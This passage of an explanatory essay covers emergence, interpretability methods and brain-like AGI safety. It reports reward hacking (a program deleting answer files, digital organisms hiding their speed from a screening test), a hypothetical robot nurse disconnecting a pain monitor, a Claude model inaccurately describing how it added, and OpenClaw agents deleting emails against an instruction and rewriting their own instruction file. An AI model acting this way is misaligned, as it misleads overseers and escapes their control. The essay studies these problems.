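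If so, a designer can't derive the system's abilities from its parts or work backwards from the desired abilities to the parts. Loosemore was mainly criticizing researchers who wanted a machine to reason according to the laws of probability and therefore planned to build it from parts that applied those laws. Such a machine might run well on a few pieces of knowledge supplied by its programmer, then gradually stop working as it learned more. He compared these researchers to the astronomers who followed Ptolemy, who could match the planets' movements by adding more circles to their model, even though planets do not move by that mechanism.

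Loosemore also imagined a mind in which 99% of the machinery made sense and the remaining 1% seemed pointless, although nothing worked without it. An engineer who built a tidier version would leave out the 1% and have almost no hope of finding it again, because nobody could infer the mechanism from the missing ability. Evolution has already found one combination that works, so Loosemore advised designers to stay as close as possible to human cognition and adjust the details by experiment. He mainly meant the mechanisms that psychologists study, so his advice doesn't necessarily favour simulating individual neurons. In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013), he proposed software that would generate large sets of models, instead of separate searches for the best model of each mental ability.

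His general warning is reasonable, but the Game of Life doesn't support it as well as he suggests. Nobody can list every pattern that will emerge in Life, yet people have designed patterns that behave as intended. As Bedau explains, gliders can act as signals, and arrangements of glider guns and other patterns can act as logic gates. Conway proved that these gates could form a universal computer by using only patterns whose behaviour he understood and arranging them to interact in known ways. Programmers do much the same when they write reliable software for computers whose behaviour is unpredictable in general.

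The answer depends on whether intelligence can be built from parts that people understand this well. Byrnes expects each circuit in the neocortex to help with the neocortex's job for a reason people can understand. Loosemore thought some essential mechanisms might have no such reason. He cited AI's slow progress as a sign that he was right, but progress would also have been slow if intelligence were merely difficult. He admitted he could be wrong and presented his argument as one about risk.

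Loosemore's remedy is to stay close to human cognition, but if a mechanism that looks pointless may be essential, nobody knows which features a designer has to copy. A model could match people in every respect that psychologists have measured and still lack the crucial 1%. Staying close to human cognition probably improves the odds, but by his own argument nobody can say by how much.

Wolfram draws a different conclusion from the same kind of system. He writes on Wolfram Science, the website of his book, that he suspects human thought is itself computationally irreducible. But since very simple rules can produce highly complex behaviour, he sees no need to base the rules of an AI on human psychology. He adds that getting such a system to perform a particular task may still be a problem, which is what worried Loosemore.

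Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* makes the much stronger claim that AGI is impossible, because the human brain is a complex system and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that a computer can run. But a system can be hard to predict and still easy to run. Rule 110 is unpredictable in general, yet a beginner can program it in a few minutes. An AGI also only has to perform well, not predict or reproduce any particular brain. Two people can both perform well without ever having the same thought.

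### Finding rules for a wanted behaviour

Someone who can't calculate which rule will produce a behaviour can still search for it by trying rules. All 256 rules for a single row are easy to try. The Game of Life belongs to a larger family, in which a cell's next state depends on whether it is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are. Each rule in this family consists of 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rules, which a computer can still try. If the positions of the live neighbours also matter, there are 2⁵¹² rules, a 155-digit number and far too many to try.

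Training can replace blind search when the target is exact. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues trained a small neural network to make a single cell grow into a picture of a lizard. Every cell used this network as its update rule. They ran the automaton for several dozen steps, compared the result with the picture, and calculated how to change each of the network's weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the cells grew into the lizard. But some of the first lizards fell apart or kept growing when the automaton ran for longer than it had in training. The researchers had to train the rule to keep the picture stable as well, and then to repair damage.

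The hand-built score in that experiment was simple because the researchers already had the picture. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a foundation model to compute the score. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad range of data, in this case images and their captions. Besides the search for lasting novelty described earlier, the method can look for a world that matches a written description. It runs a candidate rule, turns the result into images, and uses the network to convert the images and the description into lists of numbers. The more similar the lists, the higher the score, and the search keeps and varies the highest-scoring rules. A third kind of search collects worlds that look as different from one another as possible.

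Kumar and colleagues applied the method to several systems, including boids, the Game of Life and Lenia, a cellular automaton with smoothly varying states. They found forms in Lenia and flocking patterns in boids that nobody had seen before, as well as cellular automata that keep producing novelty, as the Game of Life does. The method has to run every candidate rule, so it doesn't predict what a rule will do, but it saves people from having to watch the results.

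In 2025 Nikhil Baid and colleagues extended the method in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*. They added a second model that suggests the next target based on what a Lenia world has produced so far. Pursuing one new target at a time led to more visual novelty, while requiring a single world to pass through the whole series made the sequences more coherent and easier to interpret.

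Both methods score pictures, so they are much better suited to finding lifelike shapes than intelligent behaviour. A world containing a blob that moves between walls could score well for "a creature exploring a maze" even if the blob remembered nothing about where it had been. To search for memory, a researcher would have to move the food or block a path, and measure whether the creature's behaviour changed.

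## Can an observer work out what a running system is doing?

Predicting a system's behavior means working out in advance what it will do. Explaining it means finding out, often afterwards, why the system did that and not something else. People can often do one without the other. Anyone can predict a pocket calculator's answer without knowing how it adds. An engineer with a full record of a chaotic network might trace exactly why it went quiet at a certain moment, even though nobody could have predicted when it would. Computational irreducibility means there is no shortcut to working out what a system will do, but it doesn't rule out explaining the system's behavior afterwards.

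An explanation of what a simulated brain did has to be much shorter than the full record of its activity. A list of every unit's state at every step accounts for everything the brain did, since each state follows from the one before, but nobody could learn much from reading it. An observer wants something like "it turned left because it remembered food there", with evidence that the memory caused the turn.

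### What a simulation allows

Neuroscientists usually record a small part of a living brain, and the brain never returns to exactly the same state. In a simulation, an observer can record every unit. For a model with 86 billion neurons, recording whether each neuron fires in each millisecond would take about 11 terabytes per simulated second. To store less, the observer can save the whole state occasionally and rerun only the interesting parts.

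Exact replay also makes it easier to isolate the effect of a single change. When London and colleagues added one spike to a rat's cortex, they had to look for its effect among all the brain's other activity. In a simulation, they could have run the same second twice, with and without the spike, and attributed every difference to it. An observer can also remove any unit without damaging its neighbours and put it back afterwards, or copy the whole system and try a different experiment on each copy.

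Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected new techniques to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. Interpretation is already the bottleneck for anyone who studies a simulated brain. Six years later, Kording and a colleague tested how well the usual methods of interpretation work with perfect data.

### The microprocessor experiment

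In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 computer chip as if it were an unknown brain. The chip was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the casing from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. This wiring map was in effect a complete connectome, and it was accurate enough to simulate the chip running the console's original games.

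Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore check their methods' findings against how the chip actually works, which nobody can do with a brain.

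The chip's three "behaviours" were the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The researchers simulated ten seconds of each as it started up. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for the controls.

In the removal test, the researchers disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed and 186 that only one game needed. Disabling any of the others made no difference. The 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that any program might use, so none of them is specific to *Donkey Kong* or any other game. Testing a different set of games would probably have identified different transistors. If an injury to part of an animal's brain abolished a single behaviour, an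 experimenter might mistakenly conclude that the part was responsible for that behaviour.

The researchers also applied standard methods for analysing wiring and recordings:

| Method | Apparent finding | What the researchers knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to brightness | The five examples they examined are not directly related to brightness |
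| Compare the switching of 64 transistors | Pairs are almost unrelated, but the group is strongly coordinated | Very simple interactions produce this brain-like pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | A map of which regions influence which | Some of the influences are real, while others are wrong or missing |
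| Summarize all the activity with six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches are real but say little about how the chip processes information |

The map of influences was only partly correct, and an analyst who didn't already know how the processor worked could not have told which findings to believe. The map correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results. But for *Pitfall* it omitted the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it showed communication within the decoder that Jonas and Kording considered spurious.

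The methods went wrong partly because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so comparing games reveals little about what any one part does. If removing a part stops a game, that shows only that the game needs the part. Unplugging the console also stops *Donkey Kong*, although the plug does nothing specific to that game. A transistor's activity can also vary with brightness merely because both depend on something else. Jonas and Kording thought their brightness result probably reflected different stages of the game.

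They suggested that they would have learned far more from removing parts if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one. The wiring diagram had been enough to build a working copy of the chip, but not to work out how the chip computed.

### Would the methods work better on brains?

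Jonas and Kording considered the objection that brains may suit these methods better than chips do. Brain areas appear more specialized, whereas a processor sends one instruction after another through the same few parts. If a brain region performs only one function, removing it or recording from it should reveal more.

They replied that this specialization may be partly an illusion, since neurons within one area often respond in very different ways. They also pointed out that the chip should be easier to analyse in other respects, because it is far smaller than a human brain, has no randomness, and has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. They concluded that there was little reason to expect any of the methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

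That conclusion is too strong. Simple, reliable parts don't help an observer much if every behaviour uses the same ones, and an old processor is close to the worst case. Some neurons do have a specific function, such as the one that lifts a fly's proboscis in the fruit-fly experiments. The methods should work better on systems with more specialized parts, but someone who has evolved or trained a brain-like system has to test whether its parts are specialized.

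### What the worm's wiring left out

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published most of its wiring diagram in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) analysed a more complete version and said that wiring was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be enough.

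Like the fly's connectome, the diagram doesn't give the strength or delay of a connection, and it often leaves open whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Knowing which genes a neuron uses helps, but can also mislead. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a different substance. Biologists could therefore have a nearly complete map and still be unable to predict what activating a particular neuron would do.

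Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured directly how neurons affect one another. They bred worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and glowed according to their activity. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, one neuron reliably affected the other in 1,310 of these pairs.

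They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, including indirect routes through other neurons. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but the prediction scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. It improved when the researchers chose the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their measurements, but it was still poor, so some of the missing information was evidently not in the wiring.

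One cause was that neurons also release substances that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring-based model predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms lacking a protein needed to release these substances, the responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, and some signals took less than a second.

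The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But the atlas describes modified worms, which were less active than normal ones. It also can't show what two neurons would do together, because the researchers activated only one at a time. A neuron's response to the same stimulus could also vary, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. The researchers attributed this variation partly to each worm's history and current state.

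The atlas is better for prediction than for explanation. It records that activating one neuron tends to affect another, but not what the worm uses the signal for. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) goes a little further with a simulation of neurons that control forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map like the measured one. Without stimulation, the network settled with the forward neurons more active than the reversal neurons, which suggests it is biased towards moving forward.

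Someone who builds a simulation has an advantage over biologists studying the worm, because the simulation's signals can travel only by routes written into the program. But a diagram of the connections could still be incomplete. For example, a diagram of every connection in a norn's brain would leave out the hormones that determine whether it learns from a meal.

### Reading a trained network

Observers have the same complete access to trained neural networks as to the simulated chip, but the networks are much larger and nobody designed their internal organization. Interpretability researchers try to explain a system's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

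Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's activity to detect a concept they have chosen, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A probe can find information that the network contains but never uses, so it can mislead researchers in the same way as the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness. Sparse dictionary learning breaks the activity into many features without requiring researchers to choose the concepts in advance, but they still have to work out what each feature means. An attribution graph traces how features affect one another as the network processes a single input.

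*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, uses attribution graphs to study how one of the company's Claude language models adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. An observer therefore can't rely on such a system to explain itself. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

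In July 2026, the same group published a simpler way to read what a model is working with, called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. It uses the last layer's list to score every token that could come next. The lists in the middle layers have no obvious meaning.

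To build the lens for a middle layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in that layer's list would change the final lists, both for the current token and for later ones. They average the results over a thousand texts and put them in a table, *J*. Apart from a rescaling step, they can then read any list *h* from that layer as

*token scores = W × J × h*

where *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn a final list into scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that *h* tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from the effect that *h* happens to have in one text.

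Suppose *h* is (2, 0.5, 7), and *W × J* has the row (3, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0, 3, 0) for "ant". The score for "spider" is 6 and the score for "ant" is 1.5, so the lens shows "spider". To test whether the model uses this, an experimenter can swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything else, which turns *h* into (0.5, 2, 7). Real lists are much longer and the rows for different words overlap, so the swap takes a little more algebra.

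The researchers gave a Claude model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 such problems, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in two of the three models tested and 54% in the smallest.

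This is much stronger evidence than the chip's removal test provided. Damaging almost any important part can stop a game from starting, but few changes would turn 8 into exactly 6. The researchers also checked whether they had accidentally swapped the answers along with the animals. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the model was apparently using "spider" before it had worked out "eight". *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes swapping a system's thoughts like this as an experiment neuroscientists can still only dream of.

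The swap can also show when a readout is misleading. When a model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. Someone who saw only the readout would probably have thought that both tasks depended on what it showed.

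### What the lens misses

The lens doesn't show everything a model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model text with lines of a fixed length, and it broke its own lines in about the right place. It must have been tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The lens therefore seems to show information that the model can report or use flexibly, and to miss much of its routine processing. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the information that the lens shows.

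The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, and it doesn't show how the model relates them. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, but not the connection between them. Some readouts make no sense to people, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly noted that the lens finds the variables in a computation but not how the model computes them. For the chip, that would be like reading the numbers in the registers without finding the circuit that adds them.

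The evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. According to the commentary's introduction, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, on a small model from 2019, the lens did worse than an older method, the logit lens, in all 11 layers. The logit lens leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly to the middle layer. The failed test used only 30 texts at first, but using 150 made little difference, so the number of texts may not explain the failure. Small models may lack the structure that the lens detects, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

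Researchers also disagree about the name. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a shared store through which the brain's specialized processes exchange information. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and his co-authors doubt that the comparison fits, because nobody has shown that a language model contains separate specialized processes. That is a reason to be cautious about the theory, but the results of the swaps don't depend on what the structure is called.

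### Systems that rewire themselves

After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs. In most of the brain-like systems that hope to learn as animals do, the weights change all the time. This matters more for some methods than for others:

| Method | If the weights keep changing |
|---|---|
| Recording and replay | Still works, if the saved state includes every weight |
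| Removing or stimulating a unit | Still works on a copy, but the result may soon be out of date |
| Probe or sparse dictionary | Needs refitting when the network starts to represent things differently |
| Attribution graph | Describes one run with the weights held still |
| Jacobian lens | Needs a new *J* for each set of weights |
| Swapping one concept for another | Works only while the observer's description of both concepts is up to date |

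If learning is slow, an observer can take snapshots and analyse each one as a fixed network. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 stages of one language model's training. Its author knew of published lenses only for finished models.

Snapshots are less useful if a system rewires itself as quickly as it acts. A norn's short-term weights can change sharply after one painful event, so a copy with its weights frozen would keep returning to the machine that had hurt it. To explain the real norn, an observer would have to treat the weights as part of its changing state. Each of a norn's connections has two weights, so this would add about 10,000 changing numbers.

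The Jacobian lens has another problem with spiking neurons, because it measures the effect of a tiny change. A tiny change in an integrate-and-fire neuron's voltage usually has no immediate effect on whether it fires, but occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. The observer could instead use a larger stimulus, as Randi and colleagues did. Starting every test from the same saved state would remove the differences in history and state that complicated their results. The lens also needs outputs that people can name. It could rank a norn's 16 actions much as it ranks words, but a list of muscle commands would be far harder to interpret.

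Replay can also help to explain where a habit came from. If a norn is afraid of its ball and the observer suspects that a slap last week was the cause, the observer can restore the norn from just before the slap, run the week again without the slap and see whether the fear still develops. However, the player's other actions that week were responses to the original norn. If the restored norn moves somewhere else, the player's recorded strokes will soon miss it.

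## Can a system whose goals were never written down be made safe?

Replay can show how a norn came to fear its ball, but only after the fear has formed. To make a system safe, its designer has to influence which fears and goals form, and in a brain-like system nobody writes these down. The designers of *Creatures*, for example, chose drives such as hunger and pain, and each norn's likes and dislikes developed from its experiences.

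Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, which normally includes nobody getting hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the program favours, such as a high score or survival. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agent pursues. In biological evolution the explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, but humans pursue food and sex for their own sake, so they overeat and use birth control.

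A project can therefore go wrong because the program rewards something the designer doesn't want. Even when the rewards are right, it can go wrong if the creature learns to want something that merely coincided with them.

### When the score and the purpose come apart

Experiments with simulated evolution have exposed many badly chosen rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs evolved something they did not expect.

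In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred virtual animals to walk, swim and jump. Each animal had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that sensed the limbs and turned the joints. Bodies and brains evolved together. Sims hoped for clever legs or snake-like movements, so he scored each animal on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds.

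The animals were scored on their speed, and they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which a fall turns into speed. If a rigid pole 10 metres high topples about its foot, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A mutation can easily make a body taller, whereas walking needs limbs and a brain that coordinates them. Some animals turned somersaults as they landed, which took them further. Sims solved the problem by giving each animal time to collapse before he began to measure its speed.

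Changing the score can open another loophole. Peter Krcah bred similar animals to jump, and at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some animals evolved into a long pole with a heavy head. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before, although they had not jumped.

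Software without a body can fail in the same way. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. One evolved "repair" made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

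None of these programs wanted anything. An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune is closer to a creature learning the wrong thing from the right rewards. They evolved neural networks that had to learn, during their lives, which objects were food and which were poison. The rewards were correct, but the experimenters happened to alternate food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored most of what they saw and ate an item only if the previous one had been poison. These networks scored highly, but they would have eaten plenty of poison if the items had come in any other order.

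Charles Ofria's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on safety tests. He was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to remove every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the program didn't delete them.

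Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow and passing the test, after which it could copy itself faster. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

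His test deleted the organisms that revealed their speed and kept those that didn't, so he was in effect breeding them to hide it, even though no organism intended to deceive him. A developer who repeatedly tests a brain-like system and discards every version that misbehaves similarly risks selecting versions that hide their misbehavior.

Lehman and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions partly for their surprise, so the collection can't show how often evolution goes wrong. Most of the failures also did little harm, because the researchers could watch what happened, change the score and start again, but someone whose system acts in the real world may not get a second attempt.

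### Byrnes on learning and steering

In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and starts out much like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and supplies rewards, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards.

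In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he compares a machine of this kind to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In that method, a model predicts what will happen, an actor proposes what to do, and a critic estimates how much reward it will bring. In a simple version, the critic corrects its estimate after each attempt:

*new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)*

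The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate changes.

Suppose a robot nurse receives 10 points whenever a patient's pain monitor reads zero. Bringing medicine works eight times in ten, so the robot's estimate of the reward for that plan settles around 8 points. Disconnecting the monitor would produce a zero every time, so the estimate for that plan would approach 10. Because the robot has a model of the world, it might predict this without having disconnected a monitor before, and its builders would then have had no earlier attempt to penalize.

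Even if the robot never thinks of disconnecting the monitor, its builders can't be sure what it has learned to want. It might value the patient's comfort or the zero on the screen. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until they conflict.

Byrnes says that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot" where programmers can put whatever they want. They can also choose the training environment and the rest of the design. But code that rewards a robot "when people are comfortable" has to detect comfort somehow. The programmer writes that code before the robot has learned anything, and the robot's own concept of comfort develops later, somewhere among perhaps trillions of adjustable numbers. Interpretability methods might find the concept after training, but it could change as the robot keeps learning. Human brains somehow get past this difficulty, since you mind when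 your best friend is hurt even though no gene contains a description of your friend's face.

A description of the Future of Life Institute episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* lists two options that Byrnes discusses, controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI. Roughly, the builders of a controlled AGI would try to give it particular motives. For a social-instinct AGI, they would work out which inborn drives lead to compassion and friendship in people and build similar ones into the machine. An advantage of the second option is that people are a working example, but human social drives also produce jealousy and revenge, and a machine would have a very different upbringing.

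In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, revised in 2024, Byrnes says that nobody has a solution, "not even vaguely". He expects a brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default, because its builders will leave out whatever they can. They will probably leave out a sense of smell, since some highly intelligent people were born without one, and they might leave out compassion for the same reason.

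Byrnes expects the cortex to be easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. If he is right, researchers may learn to build the intelligent part of a brain before they know how to make it care about people. He points out that Enrico Fermi invented control rods before starting the first nuclear chain reaction. Byrnes wants AGI researchers to likewise work out how to control AGI before they build it.

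In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher calls Byrnes's account "a remarkable synthesis". The same researcher had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialized training signals into the brain. Neuroscientists may still find that the two subsystems are less clearly separated than Byrnes's account suggests. Even then, the safety problem would remain, because it arises whenever people choose the rewards and the system learns the rest.

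### Minai on bounded alignment

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks that no choice of rewards could guarantee good values. In *Position Paper* (2025), he proposes aiming for "bounded alignment". An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone it affects. He says we should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

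In his view, an agent's values emerge from its drives, its body and its experience, and they may change as long as it keeps learning. Nobody can list every situation it will meet. People also disagree about values, so there is no single set for the agent to adopt.

His main argument is that making an agent safer can make it less useful. Obedience, honesty and transparency make an agent safe, but it needs autonomy, imagination and lifelong learning to be useful. A robot attendant in a nursing home that asked permission for everything would create more work than it saved. But an attendant that can invent plans can invent harmful ones, and if it keeps learning, it may lose the good behaviour it started with.

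This shows only that a capable agent could do harm. Most human nurses could poison a patient but would never consider it. Minai may also exaggerate how many of these abilities an agent needs. He lists 13, including lifelong learning, and says that even a robot waiter would need them all. Language models already do a lot of useful work with weights that stay fixed after training, so a designer may be able to leave out some of the riskier abilities without losing much usefulness.

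Minai's definition should also specify how often "almost always" is. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it will do something unacceptable about once every ten days. A million such agents would do so about 100,000 times a day. Human societies survive misbehaviour partly because people misbehave in different ways and few can do much damage alone, but a million copies of one agent might all make the same mistake at once. The definition also sets no limit on how bad the rare exceptions can be.

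Minai offers three design principles. People and agents should be able to understand one another's minds. Agents should have inborn traits that make them easier to teach or that expose bad behaviour early. Their ethical education should begin at the start of training. Developers of language models usually train a model on vast amounts of text and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. He would rather teach an agent simple values while its abilities are simple, as parents teach a small child not to have tantrums, and add harder ones as it develops.

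Minai reports no experiment that compares the two methods. Researchers could run one on small agents by teaching one group good behaviour from the start and another only at the end, then training both on unrelated tasks to see which group keeps the behaviour longer. Minai admits that even deeply embedded values may fail under stress. He also writes that if AGI becomes much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to constrain its attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

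### Control and creativity

Control is hardest when people want a system to keep inventing things. A programmer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but the designer of an open-ended system rewards something like survival or novelty and hopes that intelligence will be among the results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy. They imagine two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study and publish whatever they like, so it makes progress, but a scientist may publish a recipe for a weapon. The other has an agency that controls all research, which could prevent the weapon but might greatly slow the technology's development.

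The history of breeding gives some reason for hope. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and researchers bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. The fox breeders could judge each fox's tameness directly before letting it breed, while nobody had comparable control over the toads once they were loose among other species.

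Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether tight control is always desirable. People value art, love and justice, which they would have to give up if they cared only about reproducing. An AGI that could reflect on a badly chosen incentive and reject it might therefore be safer than one that pursued it relentlessly. This hope is fragile because people reflect with human drives, and an AGI with other drives might replace a bad goal with a worse one. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the hope is stronger if moral truths are objective and any rational agent can discover them, but philosophers disagree about that.

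They make few confident recommendations and mostly suggest experiments. For example, a researcher could run an evolving world for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. A researcher could also try to evolve solutions to a list of wanted tasks without ever producing a good solution to a forbidden task.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the discussion to open-ended agents built on language models. They define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict what it produces. If the observer stops learning, the system will always produce something later that is harder for that observer to predict. An observer who keeps watching, however, gets better at predicting it. Sheth and colleagues count an output *A* as acceptably safe at time *t* if

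*expected harm of A, given what the observer knows at time t ≤ ε*

where *ε* is the largest risk that people will accept. Outputs that meet this condition today reveal little about much later ones, so a single safety test before release is not enough.

Unpredictable output can be harmless, though. A program that composed endlessly surprising tunes could be open-ended by this definition, but it would be harmless if it could only write music. Restricting what a system can do may therefore be more practical than trying to predict what it will invent.

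In the version of the paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Sheth and colleagues describe incidents involving OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act for its user. One user told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and lost the instruction. The agent began to delete the emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to the file that guided its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

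Sheth and colleagues present such agents only as precursors of open-ended AI. The email deletion looks more like a memory fault than a new goal. The edited file is closer to the problem, because an agent that rewrites its own instructions may stop resembling the one its developers tested.

They also claim that nobody can maximize speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and a better-sealed test environment might make a system safer without slowing it down. Speed and safety do conflict when people have to inspect the results. If reviewers can check 100 designs a day and the system produces 10,000, they must slow it down or leave 99% unchecked.

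Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest that lightweight automatic monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. Designers could also limit how much each output differs from earlier ones. Another suggestion is an overseer that evolves alongside the system. But an overseer that removes only the dangers it recognizes would let the others spread, as Ofria's test did.

### Is a closer copy of the brain safer?

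Minai expects a more natural AGI to be easier to understand and teach. Eth (2017) reaches a more complicated conclusion in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, which compares AGI that programmers design from the ground up, AGI that borrows some principles from the brain, and whole brain emulation.

Eth accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that AI loosely based on the brain is the least safe kind. It would be too messy for programmers to give it values they chose, but not similar enough to a person to have human ones. An emulation of a person's brain might be messier still, but it would keep that person's compassion. As AI becomes more similar to the brain, its expected safety first falls and then rises above its starting point, in a J-shaped curve.

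Eth would therefore prefer emulations to arrive first. He thinks psychologists could screen them for antisocial tendencies, and that emulations would find it harder to improve themselves rapidly. Bostrom objected that people would still develop the more powerful designed AGI later, and so face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the emulations could help with the later transition. He cites economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people, which would let them do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

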